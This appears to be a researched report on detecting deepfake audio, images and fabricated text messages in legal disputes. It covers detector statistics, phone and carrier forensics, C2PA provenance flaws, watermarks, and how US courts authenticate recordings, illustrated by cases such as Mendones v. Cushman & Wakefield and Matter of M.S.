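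Müller and Choong ran a detector alongside the game, and it was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. It did worst on fakes from generators that use a language model to predict sound codes, the same general design as the Qwen system. It caught 83.7% of those fakes, and the players caught 65.9%.

Training improves detection slightly at most. Players in the online game learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15, then stopped improving. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but not their ability to identify them.

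Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, of Florida State University, asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They performed at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They tended to accept fake images and audio and to reject genuine video and text. Participants with legal training did no better than the others.

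Participants felt most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately. A judge who feels sure will probably not call for an expert, though she might if she knew she could not tell whether the material was synthetic.

The result is worse than the 60% to 70% that listeners scored in the studies of voices alone. Newer fakes may explain some of the gap. The choice of items may also contribute, because 28 examples spread over four types of material leave only a few of each, and one or two strange-looking genuine videos could pull a score below chance. Participants also judged each item without the information a jury would normally hear about who made a recording, when, and how it reached the court, so the experiment does not show how well people do when they have that information.

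### Forensic voice examiners

Courts sometimes hear from specialists in voice comparison. Their usual method is of limited help in detecting cloned speech, because they try to establish who is speaking and assume that the voice belongs to a real speaker. The examiner compares a disputed recording with a known sample and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if the two speakers are the same person than if they are different people. A good clone is designed to match the speaker's voice, so it can produce a high ratio.

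In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three people who routinely did forensic voice examination in the Czech Republic. In a listening task, the pair identified as synthetic 84% of the Czech sentences from fully synthetic recordings made with an older free program, but only 63% of those made with ElevenLabs. English results were similar. The two examiners tended to make opposite errors. Examiner A correctly accepted all 16 sentences from the genuine Czech recordings but detected only 4 of the 16 from the full ElevenLabs clones. Examiner B detected all 16 cloned sentences but accepted only 5 of the 16 genuine ones. The outcome of a case could therefore depend on which examiner the court appointed. Both marked nearly all of their wrong answers as uncertain.

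Examiner A then analyzed the 20 Czech recordings with the usual professional tools, knowing that some were fake. The four genuine recordings received ratios between 3.1 and 388 in favor of the same speaker. Two of the four full ElevenLabs clones received 32.7 and 14.9, well inside that range, and the examiner's conclusions did not mention that either might be synthetic. The examiner also missed three of the four ElevenLabs recordings in which only one sentence was synthetic. Changing one sentence of a real conversation may therefore be harder to detect than fabricating all of it.

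The study shows that this can happen to a practicing expert who has been warned, and with clones from 2024, which are no longer the best available. It included two examiners and four Czech speakers, too few to show how often this happens in real cases.

### Why "86% fake" is not a probability

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. A dispatch center runs it on 1,000 emergency calls, of which 10 are fake. It flags 9 of the fakes and 99 of the 990 genuine calls. Only 9 of the 108 flagged calls, or about 8%, are fake.

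Most of the flags are wrong because only 1% of the calls are fake (the base rate), not because the detector is faulty. If 300 of the 1,000 calls were fake, the same detector would flag 270 fakes and 70 genuine calls, so about 79% of the flagged calls would be fake.

| Fakes among 1,000 calls | Share of fakes caught | Share of genuine calls flagged | Fakes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Chance that a flagged call is fake |
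|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 300 | 90% | 10% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 | 88% | 1% | about 9 | about 10 | 47% |

The last row uses roughly the rates that Delgado and colleagues measured for fakes fed directly into a phone. The software catches slightly fewer fakes, which has little effect, but it raises only a tenth as many false alarms, so a flagged call is almost six times as likely to be synthetic. About half the flagged callers would still be real people reporting real emergencies. The true share of synthetic calls on an emergency line is unknown but probably well below 1%, which would make the flags even less reliable.

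If a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine items, a flag multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 9 (90% divided by 10%), whatever the odds were before. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, and odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, or about 79%.

Many detectors give each file a score between 0 and 1, and are trained to score fakes higher. If one of these detectors scores a disputed voicemail as "86% fake," telling a judge that the voicemail has an 86% chance of being fake could mislead, because nobody has checked whether 86% of the files with that score are fake. Developers can make that check and adjust the scores to match, which is called calibration, but the adjusted scores hold only for the mix of files they used.

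If half of those files were fake, a calibrated score of 86% means odds of 86 to 14, or about 6 to 1. The odds were even before the score, so the score raised them by a factor of about 6. With the same voicemail and software, that score would mean a probability of about 6% if 1% of recordings were fake, and about 72% if 30% were.

An expert should therefore report the factor, which is another likelihood ratio, and leave the starting odds to the court. This ratio compares "synthetic" with "genuine" and is separate from the voice examiner's ratio for "same speaker." *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) recommends this form for detectors and notes that forensic scientists widely accept it for stating the value of evidence. For example, an expert might write that in tests on voicemails of similar length and quality,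 scores like this one were about six times as common among clones as among genuine messages.

The judge or jury can then combine that with the other evidence. If the phone company has no record of the call, the odds of a fake were high before anyone ran the software. If three people were in the room when the target left the message, a factor of 6 should persuade few people that it is fake. Nobody knows what share of disputed exhibits are fake, and the share could be low if many people falsely dispute genuine ones, so the starting odds have to come from facts like these.

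The expert also needs to explain in the report how they got the factor. A factor based on five-second studio clips is close to worthless for a compressed voicemail with a television on in the background. Malinka and colleagues argue that a detector's score belongs in an expert opinion only if someone has validated and calibrated the detector for conditions like those of the case. Otherwise, they say, the expert should call the recording's origin inconclusive. That would frustrate a court, but it might often be the honest answer, because the expert usually doesn't know which generator a forger would have used.

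A second detector may help less than it seems to. If two detectors each give a factor of 6, multiplying the factors to get 36 is justified only if the detectors tend to make different mistakes. Two detectors trained on the same public datasets may well misclassify the same noisy recording.

A low score from a synthetic-voice detector does not show that a recording is authentic. A forger can splice genuine speech into a sentence the speaker never said, and the detector may correctly find no synthetic voice.

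## Checking phones, carrier records and signed recordings

An investigator who doubts a screenshot or a recording can look for evidence outside the file. A genuine text leaves entries on the phones that sent and received it, and often in a phone company's records. Such records helped clear Melissa Sims. Faking a screenshot of a text does not change these records, so, unlike a detector, this check works whether the forger used AI or an ordinary image editor.

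### What an examiner looks for on a phone

Each text message shown on a phone comes from a database entry that includes the time, the other person's number, whether the message was sent or received, and an ID that normally increases with each new message. An examiner copies as much of the phone's storage as the extraction software allows and searches the copy.

In *It's (Not) Just A Text Message!*, Patrick Siewert (2026), an American examiner and former police officer, describes one such search in the case of an elected official he calls Troy, who faced four felony charges over where he had voted. Troy's defense relied on a text in which the town registrar congratulated him on his new registration. The registrar had produced screenshots that cut off part of the exchange. Siewert's software displayed the full message from Troy's iPhone, but the database field that should have contained the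 words was blank. He eventually found them in another column, in raw code, with the right date and time. A hurried examiner might have taken the blank field as a sign of tampering.

Siewert found no evidence of fabrication but did not conclude that it was impossible. Examiners can rarely rule it out, because a skilled person with full control of a phone might alter its database.

Some apps insert fake texts into a phone's real message list, where they look like any others. A careless forger who uses one is easier to catch because the phone's database may record the app's name. Vestige Digital Investigations' *Assuring Your Text Messaging Evidence Is Not Spoofed* shows an Android database entry for one of these texts, in which the field for the program that wrote it contains "FakeTextMessage."

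Examiners also compare the database with other data. A phone may keep a log of notifications, so the preview of a message can remain after the message is gone. Backups are useful because a forger may not think to change them. S-RM (2026), an investigations firm, describes confirming a chat by matching the logs on the device with those in a cloud backup. If a text dated March 3 is missing from a backup made on March 10, the gap needs an explanation. There may be an innocent one, since some backups leave out messages, and restoring a phone can disturb the order of the IDs.

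The examiner checks the metadata of a picture or recording, the information stored in the file about when, how and on what device someone made it. The judge in *Mendones* also considered metadata. In *How to Spot a Fake Screenshot*, Finch compares the clock visible at the top of a screenshot with the time the phone created the file. If the clock shows 9:14 p.m. but the file dates from the following afternoon, the mismatch is a reason to investigate further. However, metadata is easy to edit, and many apps delete it when they send a file.

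The files stored around a picture are harder to fake convincingly. A phone's camera usually numbers its pictures in order, so a genuine photograph tends to appear between others from the same hour, while a generated one may be in a downloads folder beside earlier attempts. A deleted picture exposed the false report in St. Petersburg in this way.

### A threatening text offered only as a screenshot

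Suppose someone shows police a screenshot of a death threat that the target appears to have texted at 9:14 on Tuesday evening. The target denies sending it. The table shows what an investigator should find if the message was an ordinary SMS text, depending on how the screenshot came about.

| What happened | Recipient's phone | Target's phone | Carrier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target sent the threat | Incoming text from the target's number | Outgoing text, unless deleted | A text between the two numbers at about 9:14 |
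| Someone made the picture with an editor or AI | A picture but no text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Someone used a fake-text app | An entry that may name the app | Nothing | Nothing |
| Someone used a second phone saved under the target's name | Incoming text from a different number | Nothing | A text from that other number |
| Someone falsified the sender's number | Incoming text that appears to come from the target | Nothing | Incoming text in the recipient's records, but no outgoing text in the target's |
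| Someone else used the target's phone | Incoming text from the target's number | Outgoing text, unless deleted | A text between the two numbers at about 9:14 |

Carriers generally keep the numbers and times of texts for months or longer, but keep the words for a few days at most, if at all. If the target really texted "running late" at 9:14, a forger could change the words in the screenshot and leave the time alone. The carrier's records would then match the fake, and only the phones or their backups could expose it.

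A carrier's list of texts does not include messages sent over the internet. An iPhone's ordinary messaging app sends most messages to other iPhones through Apple's iMessage service, and the carrier sees only data passing through. If the supposed threat was an iMessage or a WhatsApp message, its absence from the list does not show that it was never sent. The records that helped Sims could not have cleared her of sending a WhatsApp message. Investigators therefore need to identify the service first. Each service stores its messages differently (Minnesota Lawyer, 2024).

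Deletion makes the evidence harder to interpret. A phone stores its texts in one database file, so deleting a text removes information from that file. According to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Digital Forensics and Text Messages*, an expert may be able to recover the text from either phone, but the chance falls as new data overwrites the old. If the target's phone has no trace of the threat, the target may have deleted it. Its absence from the recipient's phone is more suspicious, because someone who means to report a threat has good reason to keep it.

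The recipient's phone is the best place to start. Close-Claughton (2019), writing for a British firm of defense solicitors, notes that officers who download a complainant's phone can obtain the original message behind a screenshot. He thinks it reasonable to assume that many defendants have pleaded guilty because of screenshots, but he gives no number.

Checking the recipient's phone and carrier may not expose a falsified number, because the text really arrived. The target's own carrier is more useful in that case, since it will have no record of an outgoing text. But no carrier can tell who was holding the target's phone. A 2012 court opinion quoted in *Using Text Messages in Trial* (2015) says that proving someone wrote a text usually takes more than showing it came from their assigned number. An investigator would need other evidence, such as where the phone was and what else its user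 did around 9:14.

A fabricator can display a generated image on a screen and photograph it with an ordinary phone. The new file has a real device name and time and sits among genuine photos in the camera folder, so it may pass all the file checks described above.

### How cameras and programs sign a file

Examiners reconstruct a file's history from a phone after a dispute begins. A provenance record is signed data about that history that a camera or program attaches when it makes the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group of more than 300 organizations and individuals.

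C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of someone taking a photograph. The camera writes statements about itself and the picture, and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it was calculated from. The camera lists the statements and the hash in a "claim," signs the claim with a secret key, and embeds the whole record in the picture. If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record, which refers to the camera's.

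The signer is normally the device or program rather than the person who pressed the button, and it uses a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The camera can also get a timestamp from an independent service to confirm that the record existed at a certain moment. That requires an internet connection, so a camera that was offline may have to add the timestamp later. To check a picture, software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the certificate.

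### What a valid signature proves

In principle, a valid signature shows that the signer held a particular key and that nobody has changed the record or the data it covers since it was signed. It does not show that the statements in the record are true. C2PA (2025) says that its system does not judge whether provenance data is "true." For example, a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a staged fight or of a generated picture on a screen.

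The system has also failed at its more modest task, and the failures affected time and place, which may be all that matters in an alibi photograph. For *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the specifications and tested real products. They replaced the timestamp on a signed image without the checking software detecting the change. They also changed the location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone had left it outside the protected data, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

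Revoking a compromised certificate does not always help. Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued after a photographer showed that he could make a Nikon camera sign an AI image, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the forged image's signature as valid while another company's tool reported it as invalid, so two lawyers could honestly give a judge opposite answers about the same file. Neither tool reported the revocation.

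Signed files can also stop validating with age. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA says a trusted timestamp added before the certificate expires prevents this, but a file without one can easily stop validating before a lawsuit ends.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the C2PA standard for legal evidence. They acknowledge that a version released in January 2026 adopted some of their suggestions, but say the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. In August, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that C2PA's checks reported as an unedited Pixel photograph (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026).

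A valid record still has some value, because most people who fake a picture to win a custody dispute probably won't attack a camera's signing system when they could submit an unsigned file and hope nobody asks why it's unsigned. But if the stakes are high enough to justify the effort, a court would need other evidence that the camera recorded a real scene.

### Why a missing record means little

Most genuine pictures have no provenance record. Many devices never create one, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip existing records. A real photograph of an injury, sent to a friend through a messaging app and then forwarded to a lawyer, may arrive without one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) rightly concludes that a missing record leaves the origin unresolved.

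Between September 16 and November 1, 2026, people submitted 31,734 images to a free image-checking tool run by Uravation, a Japanese company. Only 5.8% carried C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). These figures are rough because the sample isn't random. People presumably submit pictures they doubt, and many of the images may have come from social media. The records were useful where they existed, because the tool's separate analysis of appearance rated only 39.9% of the images with recorded generative AI use as likely to be AI-generated.

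Phone makers have adopted signing unevenly. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photograph taken with its own camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 added C2PA data only to pictures edited with AI, a choice that PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) calls "extremely misguided." Under that policy, a checking tool cannot distinguish an ordinary Samsung photograph from a forgery made with unmarked software, because neither has a record. In May 2026 Google announced that it would extend signing to video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, and that Instagram would support the standard, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*.

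Apple's separate system, Reference Image mode, makes the camera sensor on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max sign the raw picture before the phone's software can process it. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA-based systems sign too late, after software that an attacker might control has processed the image. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the picture, so the two times bracket the moment of capture. That could expose someone who photographs a staged scene on Monday and reports it as Thursday's attack. However, the user has to turn the mode on beforehand, and it covers only still pictures from the main camera.

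Apple's mode may not catch a photograph of a screen either. InfoQ's launch report, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), lists this among developers' objections. Gregory, who has worked on trusted cameras for human rights groups and praises much of the design, points out in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for pictures of screens.

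On December 2, 2026, Sony opened its signing service to individual photographers. It had previously offered the service only to news organizations. Sony's cameras record depth at the moment of exposure, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen, although the system sometimes cannot tell. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Leica signs pictures on several models and that Canon launched a service for news organizations in May 2026. Nikon's service remains suspended, and Fujifilm and Panasonic have released nothing yet.

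These systems mostly protect photographs, and some protect video. None of them would establish who sent the text in a screenshot.

### Watermarks

AI companies can also mark what their generators make. Google's SynthID puts a hidden pattern into images, video and audio, and software can look for it later. Google (2026) announced in May that OpenAI and ElevenLabs would adopt it, as Nvidia already had. ElevenLabs made the voice clones in the listening experiments described earlier.

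A watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys a provenance record, and C2PA allows the watermark to carry a code that leads back to a stored copy of the record. But a missing watermark proves as little as a missing record. Someone who runs an open model privately doesn't have to add a watermark, and people can remove some watermarks, as NewsGuard did with Sora's. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark*, found unfinished code suggesting that Samsung may soon let users switch off the visible label on AI-edited pictures, though the company will probably keep adding C2PA data.

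A court learns more from finding a watermark than from finding none, but a watermark doesn't prove that the whole picture is false, because someone may have used AI only to brighten a real photograph. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a file's watermark and its signed record can contradict each other. The contradiction wouldn't show which was wrong, but it would be a good reason to examine the original device.

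### Who can get these checks done

A proper examination takes time and expensive tools. Siewert spent hours examining what was essentially one message, and says that software for making a full copy of a phone costs vastly more than software for a basic copy. One extraction tool did not support the test version of Apple's software on Troy's iPhone, and Siewert could not use another, Cellebrite Premium, because he was working for a criminal defendant. A prosecutor's examiner may therefore be able to recover data that a defense examiner cannot.

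Police do not always use the tools they have. Siewert was puzzled that nobody in law enforcement had collected the messages from either side in a case with four felony charges.

Police also have more legal access to this evidence than defendants do. In the United States, they can subpoena a carrier for the numbers and times of texts, and can search a phone with a warrant or its owner's consent. A defendant can hand over their own phone but usually needs a court's help to examine the accuser's. The federal Stored Communications Act lets a carrier give a private party numbers and times in response to a subpoena, but not the words of a message unless the sender or recipient agrees.

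Courts rarely have time for these checks before a bail hearing. In Florida, an arrested person normally sees a judge within 24 hours, and an examiner could not collect and analyze two phones by then. A defendant who cannot afford an expert can often ask the court to pay for one, but the expert's work would help at trial and come too late to prevent the first nights in jail.

A family case allows more time. In California, the hearing is about three weeks after the temporary protective order. But the person named in the order may have no lawyer to draft a subpoena, and a carrier may not answer before the hearing. A judge can postpone the hearing, but this usually keeps the order in force for longer.

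In a small civil claim, an expert may cost too much to hire. An examiner who charged $300 an hour and worked for ten hours would bill $3,000, more than many of these disputes are worth. A sensible person might pay a false $2,000 claim rather than prove that the message behind it was fake.

Some useful checks take little effort. An officer can ask the person with the screenshot to open the conversation on their phone, look at the number behind the contact's name, and note whether the message went by SMS or over the internet. This would not expose a fake-text app or a falsified number, but it would stop someone who has only a picture. Many carriers also let customers see a list of recent texts on their account, so a person accused of sending an ordinary text may be able to show an officer, that same day, that no such text left their phone. The officer should view the list on the carrier's own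 site, because a screenshot of it would be just as easy to fake.

Signing a photograph in advance is also cheap, though the camera is expensive. Sony charges $24.99 a year for its license in the United States, and its free plan covers one verification report a month. Someone who expects a dispute, such as a tenant photographing a leak or a woman photographing her bruises, could use a signing camera or phone and keep the original file. Someone who has already been framed cannot do this retroactively, and a signed picture could not show that they never sent a text.

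## How courts decide whether a recording is genuine

Many disputed recordings reach court without any of these checks, and a judge must decide whether a jury may see or hear them. In the United States, the party offering a recording (the proponent) must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. The party challenging it is the opponent. Authentication requires so little proof that a good fake can pass, but a judge who demands much more may exclude genuine recordings.

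### What the proponent has to show

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim. Iowa's rule has the same wording, and Hruska (2026) notes in the *Drake Law Review* that the burden is not high.

Rule 104(b) deals with evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. For example, a threatening voicemail helps to prove that a man threatened his wife only if he is the speaker. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) that the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact more likely than not, and does not weigh the witnesses' credibility. Under this sufficiency standard, a judge who thinks the voicemail is probably fake must still let the jury hear it if a reasonable juror could believe the wife's account of it. Under the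 stricter preponderance standard, the judge would admit it only after concluding that it was more likely genuine than not.

The jury usually makes the final decision about who is speaking in a recording, because juries decide ordinary questions of fact. This rule relies on jurors ignoring a recording if they decide it is fake. They seem likely to ignore a letter in the wrong handwriting, but less likely to ignore a vivid video. Jurors also have to recognize the fake first. People in the Florida State University experiment did slightly worse than chance at this, though they lacked the background a jury would hear.

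After the judge admits the recording, the opponent can still dispute that it is genuine by calling an expert, producing phone records or cross-examining the person who supplied it. The judge can also exclude an authenticated recording under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

Federal Rule 1101 exempts grand juries, arrest warrants and bail hearings from most of these requirements. A fabricated message can therefore get someone arrested, held and indicted before any judge asks the party offering it to show that it is genuine.

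Rule 901(b) lists examples of how to authenticate an item. The ones most useful for recordings appear below.

| Evidence that authenticates a recording | Rule | How a fake could pass |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who was present, or who made the recording, confirms it | 901(b)(1) | The witness lies or misremembers |
| An expert or the jury compares it with a known sample | 901(b)(3) | A clone matches the sample |
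| Its contents and circumstances fit the proponent's account | 901(b)(4) | The fabricator knows the same details |
| Someone who knows the voice recognizes it | 901(b)(5) | A clone sounds like the speaker |
| A witness shows that the recording system produces accurate results | 901(b)(9) | Someone alters the file afterward |

Some courts once set a stricter test for sound recordings than for other exhibits. Under a test from *United States v. McMillan*, a 1974 federal appeals case, the party offering a recording had to show, among other things, that the device worked, that its operator was competent and that nobody had changed the recording. A defendant asked for that test in *State v. Talley* (2024), but the Iowa Court of Appeals replied that Iowa had declined to adopt it in 1978. The court said that the party offering a recording has to show only enough for a reasonable juror to find it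 authentic.

### A familiar voice

*Burnley v. Valentin*, decided by a federal court in Virginia in 2026, shows how a good voice clone could pass as genuine in court. The plaintiff wanted to enforce a settlement agreement and offered a recording of a phone conversation. The defendant denied being the speaker and called the recording a deepfake. At a hearing, the plaintiff presented a witness who knew the defendant's voice, and the court ruled that this was enough to authenticate the recording.

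Daniel Capra, a law professor who serves as reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, summarized the case in an April 2026 memo. He thinks the standard was too low, because a deepfake can fool people who know the speaker well. But nobody has shown that this recording was fake, and the defendant's denial is also what one would expect from someone who regretted a real conversation.

The court in *United States v. Khalilian* was just as relaxed. The defense wanted to exclude a recording in which the defendant seemed to make threats, arguing that it could be a deepfake. Prosecutors proposed to call a witness familiar with his voice, and the court answered, "That's probably enough to get it in." Audrey Mitchell, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, doubts that this is enough scrutiny now that voices are easy to fake.

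When such a witness recognizes a voice, that is fairly good evidence against a human impostor but weak evidence against a clone. In the listening experiment by Barrington and her colleagues, people matched a clone to the real speaker 83% of the time. If a witness recognizes every genuine recording and 83% of clones, recognition makes the odds that a recording is genuine rather than cloned only about 1.2 times higher (100 divided by 83). A close friend may do better than those listeners, who were judging strangers, but would have to notice something other than the sound of the voice, such as a phrase the speaker would never use.

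A phone company's record of a call between the two parties, matching the recording's claimed time and length, would be much stronger evidence that the recording is genuine. But it would not rule out a forgery made by changing a few sentences of a real call.

The hearsay rule usually keeps out a recorded statement by someone who does not testify, when a party offers it to prove that what the speaker said is true. The rule does not keep out the opposing party's own statements, so a fabricator can avoid it by imitating the opponent. A fake confession or threat in the target's voice therefore needs little more than authentication, whereas a fake recording of a witness may require the supposed speaker to testify in person.

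### The false witness in *Mendones*

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, had no lawyer. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski, of the state court in Alameda County, California, for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. Their exhibits included videos they had badly faked, in which a woman named Geri Haas seemed to testify in their favor.

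The judge herself became suspicious because the woman's face hardly moved and the footage seemed to loop. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a jarring cut, after which the woman's movements repeat. The judge could also compare two of the videos with exhibit 36, which appeared to show the real Haas. The accent, the rhythm and loudness of the speech, and the gestures were all very different. Without exhibit 36, the judge would have had no way to know how Haas normally spoke.

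At a hearing on June 12, Maridol Mendones said some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or she could not reach them. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that on July 11 the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath about the exhibits and to explain why she should not end their case.

The best evidence that the videos involved AI is a declaration by Maridol Mendones, who said that somebody had used AI in all four videos in the group but blamed Haas for supplying the testimony. The judge did not believe her. According to its metadata, one of the videos came from the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Judge Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's own AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and need a much newer phone.

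The lack of Apple's features on an old phone does not show who made the video, since Haas or anyone else could have used another company's AI program on a different device. The metadata is better evidence of a contradiction, because a file that came straight from an old phone's camera should show a real person talking, not a generated one. The judge had also noticed entries that cameras do not normally write, including a copyright claim, and suspected that somebody had added metadata later.

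Michael Berman, writing for the electronic-evidence group EDRM, compares this to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, an earlier New York case about a harassing text message. A defense expert there showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in the supposed message. The comparison is apt, but the *Rossbach* court had an expert's analysis, while Judge Kolakowski worked it out from the file's metadata and Apple's website.

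The judge also found problems in the message screenshots. The plaintiffs said one came from Instagram and the other from a Zoom group chat on an iPhone, yet the menu bars at the bottom seemed to belong to the same app. The font and spacing in the supposed Zoom chat also looked wrong. She concluded that someone had generated or at least materially altered both screenshots. These clues would be equally useful for detecting forgeries made with an ordinary image editor.

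On September 9, 2025, after the plaintiffs contested her tentative ruling and then failed to attend the hearing, the judge dismissed the case for good. She thought a fine was too light, and that excluding the fake exhibits would have been "effectively toothless" because other fakes might "sneak through" later. She also decided against referring the plaintiffs to prosecutors, which she called too severe and not sufficiently remedial.

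Dismissing *Mendones* also spared the judge from testing the other exhibits she suspected, which she said the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to do. But dismissal works only when at least one exhibit is an obvious fake, as the *Mendones* video was. Capra called it "one of the worst deepfakes ever." If the plaintiffs had filed only the exhibits she could not test, she would have had no way to resolve her suspicion.

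The plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the use of AI, even though one of them had sworn to it. She refused on November 6, according to Futurism. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) also reported that the sanction stood.

According to *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin, the case seems to be one of the first in which a court detected a deepfake submitted as real evidence. The case gives little indication of how many better fakes courts have accepted.

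### Calling genuine evidence fake

As judges and jurors learn about cases like *Mendones*, a guilty person can more plausibly call a real recording a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. That person may persuade a judge to exclude the recording or, if that fails, persuade a juror to doubt it.

Thomson Reuters quotes a prediction that courts will see the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real recordings as fake, before they see deepfakes. In an early example, *Huang v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The California court rejected the challenge, which rested on a vague possibility.

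Even an unsupported claim of tampering can place a heavy burden on the other side. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man sued over a scuffle with casino security in Las Vegas and claimed that someone had added words he never said to the police body-camera and casino surveillance footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video, which he said could not occur naturally and cast doubt on the whole recording.

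The police department answered with a sworn statement from its systems administrator, who said the department could not add sound or pictures to the original footage. Caesars, the casino company, submitted a report from a forensic audio and video analyst, who found the company's files authentic. The judge then watched the surveillance footage privately and saw no sign of alteration. The man offered nothing in reply, and the judge ruled against him.

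The administrator's statement was weak evidence on its own, since a department accused of tampering can be expected to deny it. The outside analysis and the judge's own viewing made the denial persuasive. Caesars could easily afford an analyst, but a tenant with a video of a broken boiler may have only her own word against the same accusation.

*DeMissie* was also easier to decide than an authentication dispute. The man was accusing his opponents of spoliation, the destruction or alteration of evidence, so he had to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. If the casino had offered the video at trial, it would have had to authenticate the video, though under the much lower sufficiency standard.

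Other courts have avoided the question or left it to the jury. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant asked to inspect the government's wiretap equipment because he said some of the recordings were altered or made with AI. The judge refused, reasoning that prosecutors could authenticate the recordings by showing that the system worked, and that the defendant could make his argument to the jury. Capra was unhappy with this because jurors may then hear an accusation of forgery without any evidence for it. But if the recordings were fake, the ruling also denied the defendant one of his best chances to find out how they were faked.

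In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a man alleged that police had used AI to manipulate the body-camera video of his arrest and that prosecutors had used it to convict him. The court did not decide whether the video was genuine, because it found that he had brought some claims too late and should have brought others as a challenge to his imprisonment.

### The videos in *Matter of M.S.*

New York's highest court went much further in February 2026, when it excluded videos that nobody had shown to be fake. Child-protection officials in Erie County had accused a mother of failing to protect her 14-year-old daughter from the mother's live-in boyfriend. Their only evidence of abuse was three videos, timestamped summer 2019, that appeared to show him abusing the girl in the family's living room.

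FBI agents investigating child abuse images had found the videos on the computer of a man in Syracuse, whom the court called B.W. He told an agent that he had hacked into a security camera, watched the household for a long time and saved some clips. He did not testify, and neither did the mother, the boyfriend or the girl. The girl had denied any abuse in a recorded interview, but the Family Court judge who watched it described a frightened child in tears and gave her denials little weight.

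The county called the FBI agent and a state police investigator. The agent explained how he had found the files, and the investigator said that the room in the videos matched the living room he had searched. The mother had identified her daughter and the boyfriend in still pictures. The Family Court judge admitted the videos and found that the mother had abused her daughter and, on the basis of that finding, her son.

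Four of the seven judges on the Court of Appeals reversed. Chief Judge Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, relied mainly on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a videotape of a grocery store robbery. Under *Patterson*, the party offering a video can call someone who saw the events, someone who ran or maintained the camera, or a witness who can establish that the video accurately shows what was in front of the camera. The store owner in that case gave police the tape within two weeks but died before trial. An officer confirmed that the tape showed the store's layout, but the court found this evidence inadequate to authenticate it.

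The majority thought the Erie County videos had even weaker support. B.W. had cut them from a longer feed that nobody recovered, had kept them for about two and a half years, and faced prosecution when he handed them over. When a lawyer asked the agent whether he had noticed anything suggesting tampering, he answered "No," but he did not say that he had examined the files for it. Wilson added that deepfakes have made matching a room's details a more suspect way to authenticate a video. But he insisted that the majority was not deciding whether these videos were altered, and that failing to authenticate evidence does not make it false.

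Judge Troutman, in dissent, replied that nobody had said the word "deepfake" in Family Court. The lawyers there had objected to the gap in the videos' chain of custody and suggested that someone might have altered them. The theory that B.W. had used real footage of the family to fabricate the abuse appeared only on appeal.

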